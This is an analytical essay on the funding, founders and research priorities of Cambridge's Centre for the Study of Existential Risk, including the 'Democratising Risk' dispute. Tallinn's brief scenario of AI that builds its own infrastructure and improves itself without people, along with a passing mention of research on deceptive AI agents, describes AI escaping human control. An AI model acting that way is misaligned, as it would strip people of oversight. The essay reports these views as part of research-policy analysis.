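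In 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes announced a five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, which supports research at Cambridge, and matching funds from philanthropists and foundations. They thanked nine other donors by name, including the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, but gave no sums and did not say what any of the gifts were for. CSER's climate research grew soon afterwards, so Grantham may well have paid for some of it, but the only evidence is the foundation's name.

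The clearest case of a funder choosing what CSER would write about had little to do with AI. According to the University of Cambridge, the Global Challenges Foundation commissioned two reports from the centre in 2019, one on the international governance of global catastrophic risk and one on the drivers of that risk. The first was Kemp and Rhodes's survey of the rules for eight hazards, including AI.

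The Survival and Flourishing Fund collects applications, and a changing group of assessors recommends how much each applicant should get. Other people, mainly Jaan Tallinn, then provide most of the money. The fund's list shows recommendations, so actual payments may have differed. It recommended $40,000 and then $50,000 for CSER in 2019, and $145,000 in 2021, all as general support. In 2024 it recommended $280,000 for AI:FAR, more than the three CSER recommendations combined.

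The table lists the grants in order. A dash means that the sum is unknown.

| Date | Donor | Sum | Purpose | Earmarked for one risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2018 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 | Extreme technological risk | No |
| 2019–2024 | Isaac Newton Trust and matching donors | – | CSER's research programmes | No |
| 2019 | Hauser-Raspe, Blavatnik and Grantham foundations | – | Not stated | Unknown |
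| 2019 | Global Challenges Foundation | – | Two reports on global risk | No |
| 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $90,000 | General support | No |
| 2019–2022 | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $1,606,435 | A Science of Global Risk | No |
| By 2020 | Future of Life Institute | – | Types of general AI and their risks | AI |
| 2020–2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $57,000 | An American charity's help for CSER | No |
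| 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $145,000 | General support | No |
| 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $6,917 | A research assistant on the lessons of Covid-19 | Pandemics |
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $1,000,000 | A director for five years | No |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | – | Tests for AI agents | AI |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $280,000 | AI:FAR | AI |
| 2025 | Carl Feinberg | Several million dollars | An endowed professorship | No |

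The table leaves out $16,000 that the same fund lists for Haydn Belfield in 2024, because it was a personal scholarship. The scholarship was for work on the international governance of dangerous technologies, "including AI".

The last gift in the table may matter most in the long run. Carl Feinberg, who made his fortune in software for global markets, endowed the Rees Feinberg Professorship of Global Risk. University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes the endowment only as "multi-million-dollar". The university invests the endowment and spends the income, so the post has no end date. If the gift were $5 million and the university spent 4% a year, the professorship would receive $200,000 annually. That is much less than either Templeton grant provided, but it would continue for decades after those projects ended. University of Cambridge's *Spotlight on cultivation* gives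 the professorship's subject as global catastrophic risk in general, so whoever holds the post will presumably decide how much of the work concerns AI.

### Money that leads back to Tallinn

Tallinn paid CSER's first bills in 2012. Most of his later support is harder to see because it went through other organisations.

One of them was the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity that gives university research groups free services and support. Rice's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records that Tallinn gave about $5 million to its grants programme in December 2017. In 2019 BERI announced that it would hand over the grant-making that Tallinn funded. That year it provided about $2 million to start the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended its first grant to CSER within months. The $90,000 of 2019 therefore passed from Tallinn through BERI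 and the fund to Cambridge. From 2020 on, the fund's entries for CSER and AI:FAR name Tallinn as the source.

CSER also thanked BERI among its donors in 2019. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reports that BERI had received more than $7 million from Tallinn, more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy and more than $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by July 2022. Most of whatever BERI gave CSER probably came from Tallinn.

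The link through the Future of Life Institute is weaker. Tallinn co-founded both the institute and CSER, according to SCAI's speaker biography, *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). In 2019 and 2020 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $630,000 for the institute, either from Tallinn directly or from an account started with his donations. But the institute had other donors, including Elon Musk, who gave $10 million in 2015. There is good evidence that Tallinn helped create the institute, which paid for CSER's director, but none that he supplied the money for that grant or had a say in it.

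Recommendations traceable to Tallinn's own money total $572,000, or about 10% of the known sums since 2015. Including the director's post raises the share to 27%. Neither the Templeton foundation nor the Isaac Newton Trust has a documented connection with Tallinn. Feinberg came to CSER through another founder, his friend Martin Rees.

Tallinn co-founded the centre but has given it surprisingly little through the fund. CSER does not appear in the fund's recommendations for 2022, 2023, 2025 or 2026, although the main round of 2026 alone was expected to distribute $63.64 million. CSER may not have applied. In the 2021 round, which gave CSER $145,000, the fund also recommended $171,000 for the parliamentary group on future generations that CSER had helped to create, and $1 million for David Krueger's research group at Cambridge.

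Krueger's group worked on AI safety and was not part of CSER. *May 2021* (2021), a list of grants by the effective altruist Long-Term Future Fund, shows an even wider gap. The fund offered Krueger's new laboratory up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computing. CSER got $6,917 for an assistant to two of its AI specialists, Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin, but the work was about Covid-19. Donors who wanted technical AI research at Cambridge could fund Krueger without turning CSER into an AI centre.

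### Did AI research grow when the money came?

If funders had steered CSER towards AI, AI's share of its work should have risen after donors who worried most about AI gave money. Earmarks should have favoured AI over the other risks, and research on those risks should have shrunk when such donors provided most of the money.

Tallinn was CSER's main funder at the start, but the centre's early events were more often about biology than AI. This does not fit the timing expected if the AI share followed the seed money.

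AI's share of the publications fits the funding better from 2019 to 2022. The first grant recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund came in the second half of 2019, and AI's share rose from 24% in the lists up to February 2020 to 34% in the later ones. Research takes a year or more to appear in print, so one would expect a rise in about 2020 and 2021.

This reading is doubtful, though, because the rise is small enough to be chance. It also coincided with the second Templeton project, which began in December 2019 with a much larger grant from a donor with no special interest in AI. The Templeton World Charity Foundation lists a paper on AI in agriculture among that project's results, alongside work on climate change and human population, so funding that wasn't specific to AI paid for at least some of the AI research.

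The best evidence of funder influence is a single appointment. CSER hired John Burden with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. Without it, CSER would probably have had one fewer AI specialist, which matters in a centre of its size. But Avin and Ó hÉigeartaigh had been writing about measuring AI since at least 2018, before Burden arrived, so the grant seems to have expanded a line of research they had already chosen.

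The count of publications ends in August 2022, so it does not cover the period after the institute's $1 million, the Open Philanthropy award or the $280,000 for AI:FAR. The available information about CSER's staff does not suggest a rapid shift towards AI. By January 2025, eighteen months after the institute's director took up his post, both Burden and Ó hÉigeartaigh were on CSER's list of alumni.

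### What donors earmarked

Earmarks favoured AI over other single risks. Three of the known grants were restricted to AI and only one to anything else, the $6,917 for Covid-19, although Grantham's gift may have been for the environment. No known grant was earmarked for nuclear weapons.

Alexandru Marcoci's 2024 award had the strictest limit on topic. Open Philanthropy was paying only for tests of AI agents, so a researcher who wanted to study volcanoes could not have applied.

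But only 5% of the known money was earmarked for AI, all of it the $280,000 for AI:FAR. Some or all of that may have gone to CFI, where the programme's director now works. If all of it did, CSER received no known money earmarked for AI.

The two AI grants of unknown size would raise AI's share of the known money, but probably not to 30%, its share of the publications. They would have to total about $2.1 million to do that. Open Philanthropy gave $517,693 to another Cambridge team in the same competition that Marcoci won, and the Future of Life Institute's project is known to have paid for one new researcher. Most of the other missing sums seem to have been for broad purposes, so including them would lower AI's share.

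Counting CFI as part of CSER would raise AI's share of the money from 5% to nearly three quarters. The Leverhulme Trust's £10 million grant to CFI was worth about $15 million when CFI won it, more than twice all the known grants to CSER. Including it would misrepresent CSER's budget, because the grant was for a separate centre, though CSER lists the launch of CFI among its own achievements.

The Leverhulme grant's earmark for AI is poor evidence that the donor chose the subject, because the applicants had proposed it themselves.

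### What happened to everything else

Broad grants let CSER study risks that no donor had asked about. Funders' preferences do not explain very well why it took up volcanoes, for example. The Templeton foundation did not mention them when it described its second project, but Lara Mani, who joined CSER during that project, made them one of the centre's subjects.

Donors associated with AI did not insist on the subject either. The Future of Life Institute paid for a post that went to Matthew Connelly, whose planned history of the end of the world had no part on AI. In describing the grant, the institute praised only two papers by name, those on extreme climate change and huge eruptions. CSER probably supplied some of the wording, since the description includes a statement that the centre could not have recruited a director of this calibre without the institute's support. Even so, the institute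 would probably have chosen other papers to justify $1 million if it had wanted CSER to concentrate on AI.

Tallinn's money also supports work outside AI. In the 2021 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $175,000 of his money for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which is concerned with food after a catastrophe, and in the first half of 2023 it recommended another $1,159,000. A CSER researcher who wanted to study famine after a nuclear war could reasonably have hoped for his support.

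2023 and 2024 are the only years in which donors concerned about AI may have dominated CSER's new funding. Templeton's second grant ended in November 2022, and the institute's million is the largest known gift between then and Feinberg's. CSER lost most of its climate researchers in those years, as we would expect if funders influenced its research.

But CSER also lost AI researchers, and the more likely cause is the end of its general funding. The Isaac Newton Trust's grant ran from 2019 to 2024 and probably paid for CSER's posts in any field until August 2024. When general funding ends, AI researchers have more alternative sources of money than researchers on fossil fuel supply. CFI was hiring, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was supporting dozens of AI organisations, and Open Philanthropy was running competitions. This would be a form of funder influence, because who could afford to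 stay in the field would depend on donors' preferences, even though nobody had told CSER what to study. There is little evidence of this at CSER. Marcoci had an AI grant but was still on the alumni list nine months later.

A separate fellowship in Cambridge shows how the wider funding for existential risk research was changing. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy gave £661,720 for students to research existential risks in general. It gave £809,000 for a later round, by which time the programme focused on risks from advanced AI. The organisers may have changed the focus themselves, with the funder following their lead. But anyone at CSER looking for money in those years would have seen more of it going to AI.

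### Donors who already agreed

Feinberg seems to have chosen CSER because it already did what he wanted. His worries included pandemics, AI, nuclear confrontation, climate change and a solar flare that cuts off a region's electricity, a list close to CSER's own research topics. He told the University of Cambridge that he hoped the centre would "continue what it's doing" and perhaps broaden its scope a little. His gift will make CSER larger and more permanent, but there is no sign that he wanted different priorities.

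A research centre can also influence its funders. The University of Cambridge claimed in 2021 that CSER had influenced the Future of Life Institute, and cited a testimonial from the institute's president. If the claim is even partly true, the institute's later gift went to a centre that had helped shape its views.

Applicants who tailor their proposals are the hardest to detect, because they leave no record of the ideas they dropped. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes it easy to guess what will succeed, because it publishes Tallinn's priorities and says that funders' priorities play "a guiding role", although its assessors can recommend other work. After 2021, the only CSER programme on its list is AI:FAR. CSER's staff may have concluded that an AI programme had a better chance than the centre as a whole, or Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran AI:FAR and had to find money for it, might have applied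 anyway.

CSER's drafts and rejected applications would help settle whether the AI share followed the money, since they would show whether its researchers had wanted to do something else. Very few are public. The best documented is the 2013 bid to the European Research Council to study existential risk in general, made before CSER had any researchers of its own.

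## Whether the AI share followed the founders or the researchers' own judgement

If CSER's founders determined what it studied, its research should match their concerns and change as founders came and went. This is hard to test because their concerns differed. A centre that followed Jaan Tallinn's interests would work mainly on AI, while one that followed Martin Rees's would study many dangers. About 30% of CSER's publications are on AI, which is roughly what one would expect if all the founders had some influence, but the share might be the same if none of them had any.

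### What the founders fear now

Feder (2026), *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, reported in *Physics Today* in August that Rees's worst nightmare is an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of the world's electricity and internet networks. Rees said that others can detect someone building a nuclear weapon, but that "a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen". He had already warned in *A Christmas message from Martin Rees* (Rees, 2015) that cities would be paralysed without electricity and that supermarket shelves would empty within days if supply chains failed.

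Rees takes AI seriously, but in *AI poses a threat on the scale of the pandemic* (Rees, 2023) he said it would not bring about the death of humanity. In a later interview for Keen On America, he was "very skeptical" about an AI takeover and more worried about people's dependence on systems that can fail. A podcast summary on CSER's website, however, describes him as counting AI among the foremost existential risks. Both descriptions could be right if his main fear about AI is that a network will fail.

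Hebden reported that Rees also wanted a broad centre from the start. Rees was later one of four editors of *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introduction to the whole field. CSER's work on disease, climate and volcanoes is therefore not enough to show that its researchers resisted their founders.

Huw Price has continued to defend attention to AI. In July 2023 he and Matthew Connelly, CSER's new director, answered a *Nature* editorial calling for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), they saw no reason why people could not worry about present and future harms together. They added that the two are connected, since apps that damage people's mental health could leave a society less able to deal with any other threat.

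Price (2023) developed the argument alone that October in *Big Bang, Low Bar*. His rule is that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compared AI with commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year. He offered that rate, roughly one accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. But flights are repeated events, and he did not say what would count as one "flight" for AI. His rule also applies to engineered viruses, so it is a reason to study AI but not to study it more than anything else.

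Tallinn's concern has changed little since his 2012 Cambridge lecture. In his third interview on the podcast Manifold, he described a future in which AI builds its own infrastructure and improves itself without human help. Such an AI would no longer need people, and he compared their position to that of species humans have driven extinct.

### Tallinn's investments in AI companies

Tallinn has also invested heavily in the AI industry, which he fears. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* reports that he invested more than $100 million in over a hundred start-ups, hoping to "displace money that doesn't care". He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. During the pandemic he led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff who thought OpenAI was not focusing enough on safety.

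He had doubts about Anthropic even then, because a new competitor might speed up the race. He did not take a seat on its board and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, who had helped CSER in its first year. By 2023 he had decided that "Plan A failed". He still thought Anthropic was the most safety-conscious of the laboratories he had seen, but he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems. He wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train them.

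A suspicious reader might say that Tallinn, a founder with shares in AI companies, benefits when respected academics treat the technology as powerful and its makers as responsible. A more sympathetic reader might say he bought the shares because AI frightened him, and that he meant both CSER and the investments to address the same problem. Tallinn's account supports the sympathetic reading, though he could be sincere and still have a conflict of interest.

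CSER's work gives little support to the suspicion that its founders drove its share of AI research. One of its researchers developed a bond-index project that, as Feder describes it, could help large investors avoid putting money into fossil fuels or AI. That is close to the opposite of Tallinn's strategy, which was to invest in AI companies before less careful investors did.

CSER may have helped OpenAI's reputation more than any other AI company's. Tallinn had offered to support OpenAI's safety research but ended up putting no money into it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Sean_o_h, wrote that he came to trust OpenAI more after working with its researchers on *Towards Trustworthy AI*. He expects the report made other people trust the company more too. Meanwhile, he says, OpenAI's leaders were writing contracts that would take away employees' equity if they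 criticised the company after leaving.

### Where the founders' wishes and the research part

Most of CSER's AI research was about governance, misuse and measurement, and only a little was about machines becoming more capable than the people who made them. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Six Month Report* for the middle of 2019 describes a typical example, in which four researchers from CSER and CFI spent a day discussing foresight, targeting and misinformation with the British government's advisers on data ethics. Misleading voters with targeted advertising is a very different danger from the one Tallinn described to Price in the taxi. The founders may have helped to put AI on the agenda, but the researchers seem to have chosen their own questions about it, or taken them from governments that wanted advice.

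The timing does not fit the founder explanation either. Price, who had wanted academics to take machine intelligence seriously, stopped directing CSER's main project in September 2018. Rees, the founder least worried about an AI takeover, led the next one from December 2019. If the founder in charge had mattered much, AI's share of the publications should have fallen, but it rose from 24% to 34%, although the rise could be chance. Price's influence may also have outlasted his tenure, since Shahar Avin and others hired under him were still writing about AI.

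CSER's work on other subjects matches the founders' interests poorly. Price had excluded volcanoes from the centre's remit, but CSER studied them. Rees came to catastrophic risk through nuclear disarmament, but almost none of the centre's publications up to 2022 were about nuclear weapons.

The Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) at the University of Chicago, which the physicist Daniel Holz started a few years after CSER, covers a similar mix of topics. According to Feder, its students have studied how to deter a nuclear-capable Iran, the climate after a nuclear war, the use of wastewater to monitor pandemics, and deception by AI agents. Holz argues that the danger from AI is generally "AI plus something else", such as AI in nuclear command systems. So a centre can arrive at a broad portfolio that includes AI without CSER's founders. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Holz is a cosmologist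 like Rees, and the Future of Life Institute has funded both centres.

### "Democratising Risk"

The clearest case of a CSER researcher challenging the field's priorities in print came at the end of 2021, when Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk* with Carla Zoe Cremer. She had been a visiting student at CFI and was by then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that the study of existential risk depended too heavily on an unusual set of moral beliefs, weak methods and a few rich donors.

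They called the dominant way of thinking the "techno-utopian approach" and traced it to three beliefs:

- Transhumanists think it valuable for people to use technology to become something more than human.
- Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible in the universe, so they count it as an improvement if more happy people come to exist.
- Strong longtermists hold that in some decisions the effects on the distant future should settle what we do.

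Anyone who combines these beliefs will regard a permanent halt in technological progress as an existential catastrophe, even if humans then lived fairly and sustainably for another billion years. Cremer and Kemp thought that few people would agree. They cited a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

Cremer and Kemp thought that searching for a single hazard that could kill everyone pushed AI up the list of priorities. Researchers can use the plentiful data on climate change to argue that warming will probably not kill everyone, but with no data on a superintelligent machine, they can't rule out any story about how it might. Cremer and Kemp warned that a field searching for such a hazard "will end up writing science fiction". They wanted researchers to ask how much each danger adds to the overall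 risk, given how vulnerable societies are and how they respond.

Cremer and Kemp also objected to the way researchers use expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Nick Bostrom had considered a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will exist in the future. On those figures, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ saves 10³² people in expectation, far more than have ever lived. With numbers this large, almost any speculative danger to the distant future can outweigh a certain disaster today. They suggested that a risk should pass some test of plausibility before it gets much of the field's attention.

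This is close to the reverse of Price's rule, under which people need less evidence to take a danger seriously as the stakes rise. The disagreement is limited, since Price did not want people to worry about every suggested danger, and he relied on the fact that leading AI scientists, such as Stuart Russell, were giving the warnings. But he would put the burden of proof on those who dismiss a danger, while Cremer and Kemp would put more of it on those who warn of one.

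Cremer and Kemp also criticised the assumption that nobody can stop a technology from arriving. They noticed that people in the field were often willing to ban dangerous biological experiments but rarely suggested halting AI. They suspected this was because AI, unlike the experiments, is central to the techno-utopian future. The usual alternative is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, but they thought this was harder than a moratorium because it requires knowing years ahead which inventions will be dangerous.

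In their 2021 paper "Democratising Risk", Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp feared that warnings of extinction could themselves do harm. Governments have often used emergencies to take powers that they did not give back, and the threat of nuclear war had left successive American presidents able to order an attack alone. From the field itself, they cited Nick Bostrom's discussion of a world in which every citizen wears a tag with cameras and microphones. They proposed letting ordinary people deliberate over which risks are worth taking, for example in citizens' assemblies, and bringing in researchers with different values and backgrounds.

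### How much of it was about CSER

Very little of the paper is about CSER. The works Cremer and Kemp criticised most were by Bostrom and Toby Ord, both at Oxford. In a footnote on funding, they mention that Tallinn co-founded CSER and that Elon Musk sat on its advisory board. Most of the other donations listed there went to other organisations. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. AI received 59% of that total, about twice its share of CSER's publications. Shares of grants and shares of papers are different measures, but CSER's research priorities evidently differed from the funding priorities of the field's largest donor.

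Some of the criticism applies to CSER. Cremer and Kemp faulted *Future Proof*, which CSER lists among its publications on AI, for recommending research on safe advanced AI instead of delay or public oversight. They also cited "epistemic security", a subject CSER works on, as an example of researchers using the language of security, which they thought governments could exploit.

Elsewhere they used CSER's research to support their case. They named Avin's classification of catastrophes as one of the few alternatives to the dominant approach, and they repeated the centre's argument that moderate volcanic eruptions could have catastrophic effects. Their advice on climate change nearly matched what Ó hÉigeartaigh had told CSER's anniversary panel earlier that month.

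### What happened to the authors

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), a post published with the paper, Cremer called the paper the most emotionally draining piece of writing she and Kemp had ever done. It had gone through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers. Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because they expected them to be sceptical. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

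According to Cremer, some reviewers said that the techno-utopian approach did not exist or did not dominate the field, then tried to stop the paper from being published. Senior scholars told the authors privately that they might lose funding if they criticised central figures in effective altruism. Cremer did not know whether that fear was justified, and she did not name the scholars or say where they worked. Others thanked the authors but asked not to be named.

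Several funders replied in the discussion. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to help pay for critical work. Another grant-maker wrote that the paper would not count against the authors or their institutions. A third said whoever had warned them was not speaking for Open Philanthropy. The head of EA Funds said the organisation wanted to fund such critiques.

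These assurances are probably sincere, but funders can still influence research entirely through what applicants believe. Cremer's account is the best evidence that some researchers in the field believed criticism was risky. It is weaker evidence about CSER, where Kemp still worked the following August. He published *Climate Endgame* that month, and the Future of Life Institute, one of CSER's donors, later praised it.

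Critics of the paper mostly complained about its breadth. One commenter, Rubi, thought Cremer and Kemp had asserted many of their points without arguing for them and had ignored obvious replies. For example, they did not discuss how a democratic process could represent people not yet born. Another commenter doubted that the United States, China and Russia would all give up a useful technology without the kind of global governance that Cremer and Kemp distrusted. Others said Bostrom had presented mass surveillance as a possible answer to a hypothetical problem and had written at length about its dangers.

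The authors answered that they had meant to list open questions, as a research agenda does, not to settle them. They pointed out that Bostrom had published his idea in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications, and had repeated it in a popular magazine. They also denied hating longtermism, saying that both were longtermists, "probs just not the techno utopian kind". A later commenter wrote that Émile Torres, a much harsher critic of longtermism, had originally been a third author, and thought this might explain why some reviewers had found the draft hostile.

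Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director at the time, was one of the sceptical reviewers. By the authors' account, he had called the draft polemical several times. He had also advised them to concentrate on one section and compare the approach with its alternatives. When another commenter hinted that he might be Rubi, he denied it and asked the moderators to check. He said he was on leave and had not read the current version, which he imagined was much better than the draft he had seen. Kemp had therefore published a paper that his own director had criticised, that named one of the centre's founders in a note on donors, and that some colleagues in the field had tried to stop. That is hard to reconcile with founders or managers deciding what people at the centre could write.

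### The reasons CSER gives

Researchers who set their own priorities should be able to explain them, and should change them when the evidence changes. CSER has done this for some subjects, giving reasons for its neglect of nuclear weapons and for its change of mind on climate. On climate, it mostly changed its opinion of how useful it could be, and nobody at the centre claimed to have discovered that warming was more dangerous than they had thought.

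S. M. Amadae, the centre's present director, told Feder that a volcanic eruption, climate change and a nuclear winter can all lead to food shortages, so one measure may help against many threats. This is a good argument for studying several risks together, but it does not show how much of the work should be about AI.

CSER does not seem to have published a comparison that would justify giving AI more attention than biology, though its reasons for leaving other subjects alone would also apply to AI. At its anniversary panel, Rees said that AI had attracted more attention and funding, and that Britain had new centres for it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute. If a crowded field was a reason to stay out of climate research, it might also have been a reason to do less on AI.

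Ó hÉigeartaigh's forum comments, posted as Sean_o_h, come closest to an answer. He says that AI companies pay people to sit on the committees that write technical standards, while the few independent academics who attend have to fit the work around teaching and fundraising. A field can therefore have plenty of people overall but too few without a commercial interest. This is a reasonable case for AI research at a university, though he made it years after CSER had chosen the subject.

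CSER's researchers have also disagreed with founders about biology. On the anniversary panel, which included Rees, Lalitha Sundaram played down the immediate danger from lone bioterrorists. In 2026 Rees still gave a lone person in a laboratory as his example of a worst nightmare. Their views may be similar, since she expected the danger to grow and he could fear such an attack without thinking it likely.

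### Who applies and who leaves

CSER can only study what its applicants know about, but recruitment does not seem to explain most of the AI share. Only one of its first three researchers came to work on AI, and much of its later AI research came from people who changed direction after they arrived. Recruitment could still be the explanation if CSER was choosing people who were already inclined to make that change.

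Departures may even have held down the AI share. Ó hÉigeartaigh complained that 80,000 Hours, the effective altruist careers organisation, had long steered people towards AI companies. When he followed the links from one of its videos, three of the top five jobs were at companies trying to build general AI. He believes that this advice drew away idealistic people who would otherwise have accepted academic salaries, and that funders lost interest in university research because they assumed the exciting work was happening elsewhere. He runs a university programme that competes for the same people and money, so he has an interest in the matter. None of the people known to have left CSER's AI group clearly went to a company.

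Few people did work relevant to very advanced AI, even at CFI, the centre next door. Someone had counted the equivalent of 25 full-time staff working on AI governance there, and Sean_o_h replied that perhaps a quarter of them did such work. That would be about six people, only slightly more than the four or five AI specialists at CSER a few years earlier.

CSER's master's course may change who applies. Feder reports that its first class had about 30 students from 14 countries, with backgrounds including mathematics, philosophy, medicine and politics, and that some wanted to stay for a PhD.

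### The rise of AI everywhere

The count of CSER's publications stops in August 2022, so the 30% cannot be explained by the general-purpose chatbots that reached the public at the end of that year. Since then, almost any centre that studies technology or government has had more reason to write about AI.

But interest had been growing for years before that. Price told Hebden in 2015 that AI risk was much more mainstream than two years earlier, partly thanks to CSER. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, Tallinn said that people could now discuss AI safety in public without being ostracised, and that there was far more talent and money for work on existential risk. Some of CSER's AI papers probably came from this wider interest. It would have reached the centre's researchers through conferences, co-authors and requests from governments, no matter who had founded the centre.

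The same pressure should have raised the AI share since 2022. The few figures available show no jump. AI accounted for 21% of CSER's headlines in early 2024, but there were only twelve headlines, too few to rule out a jump. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for XLab or any other centre that studies several existential risks, so there is no way to tell how much of CSER's interest in AI was particular to Cambridge.
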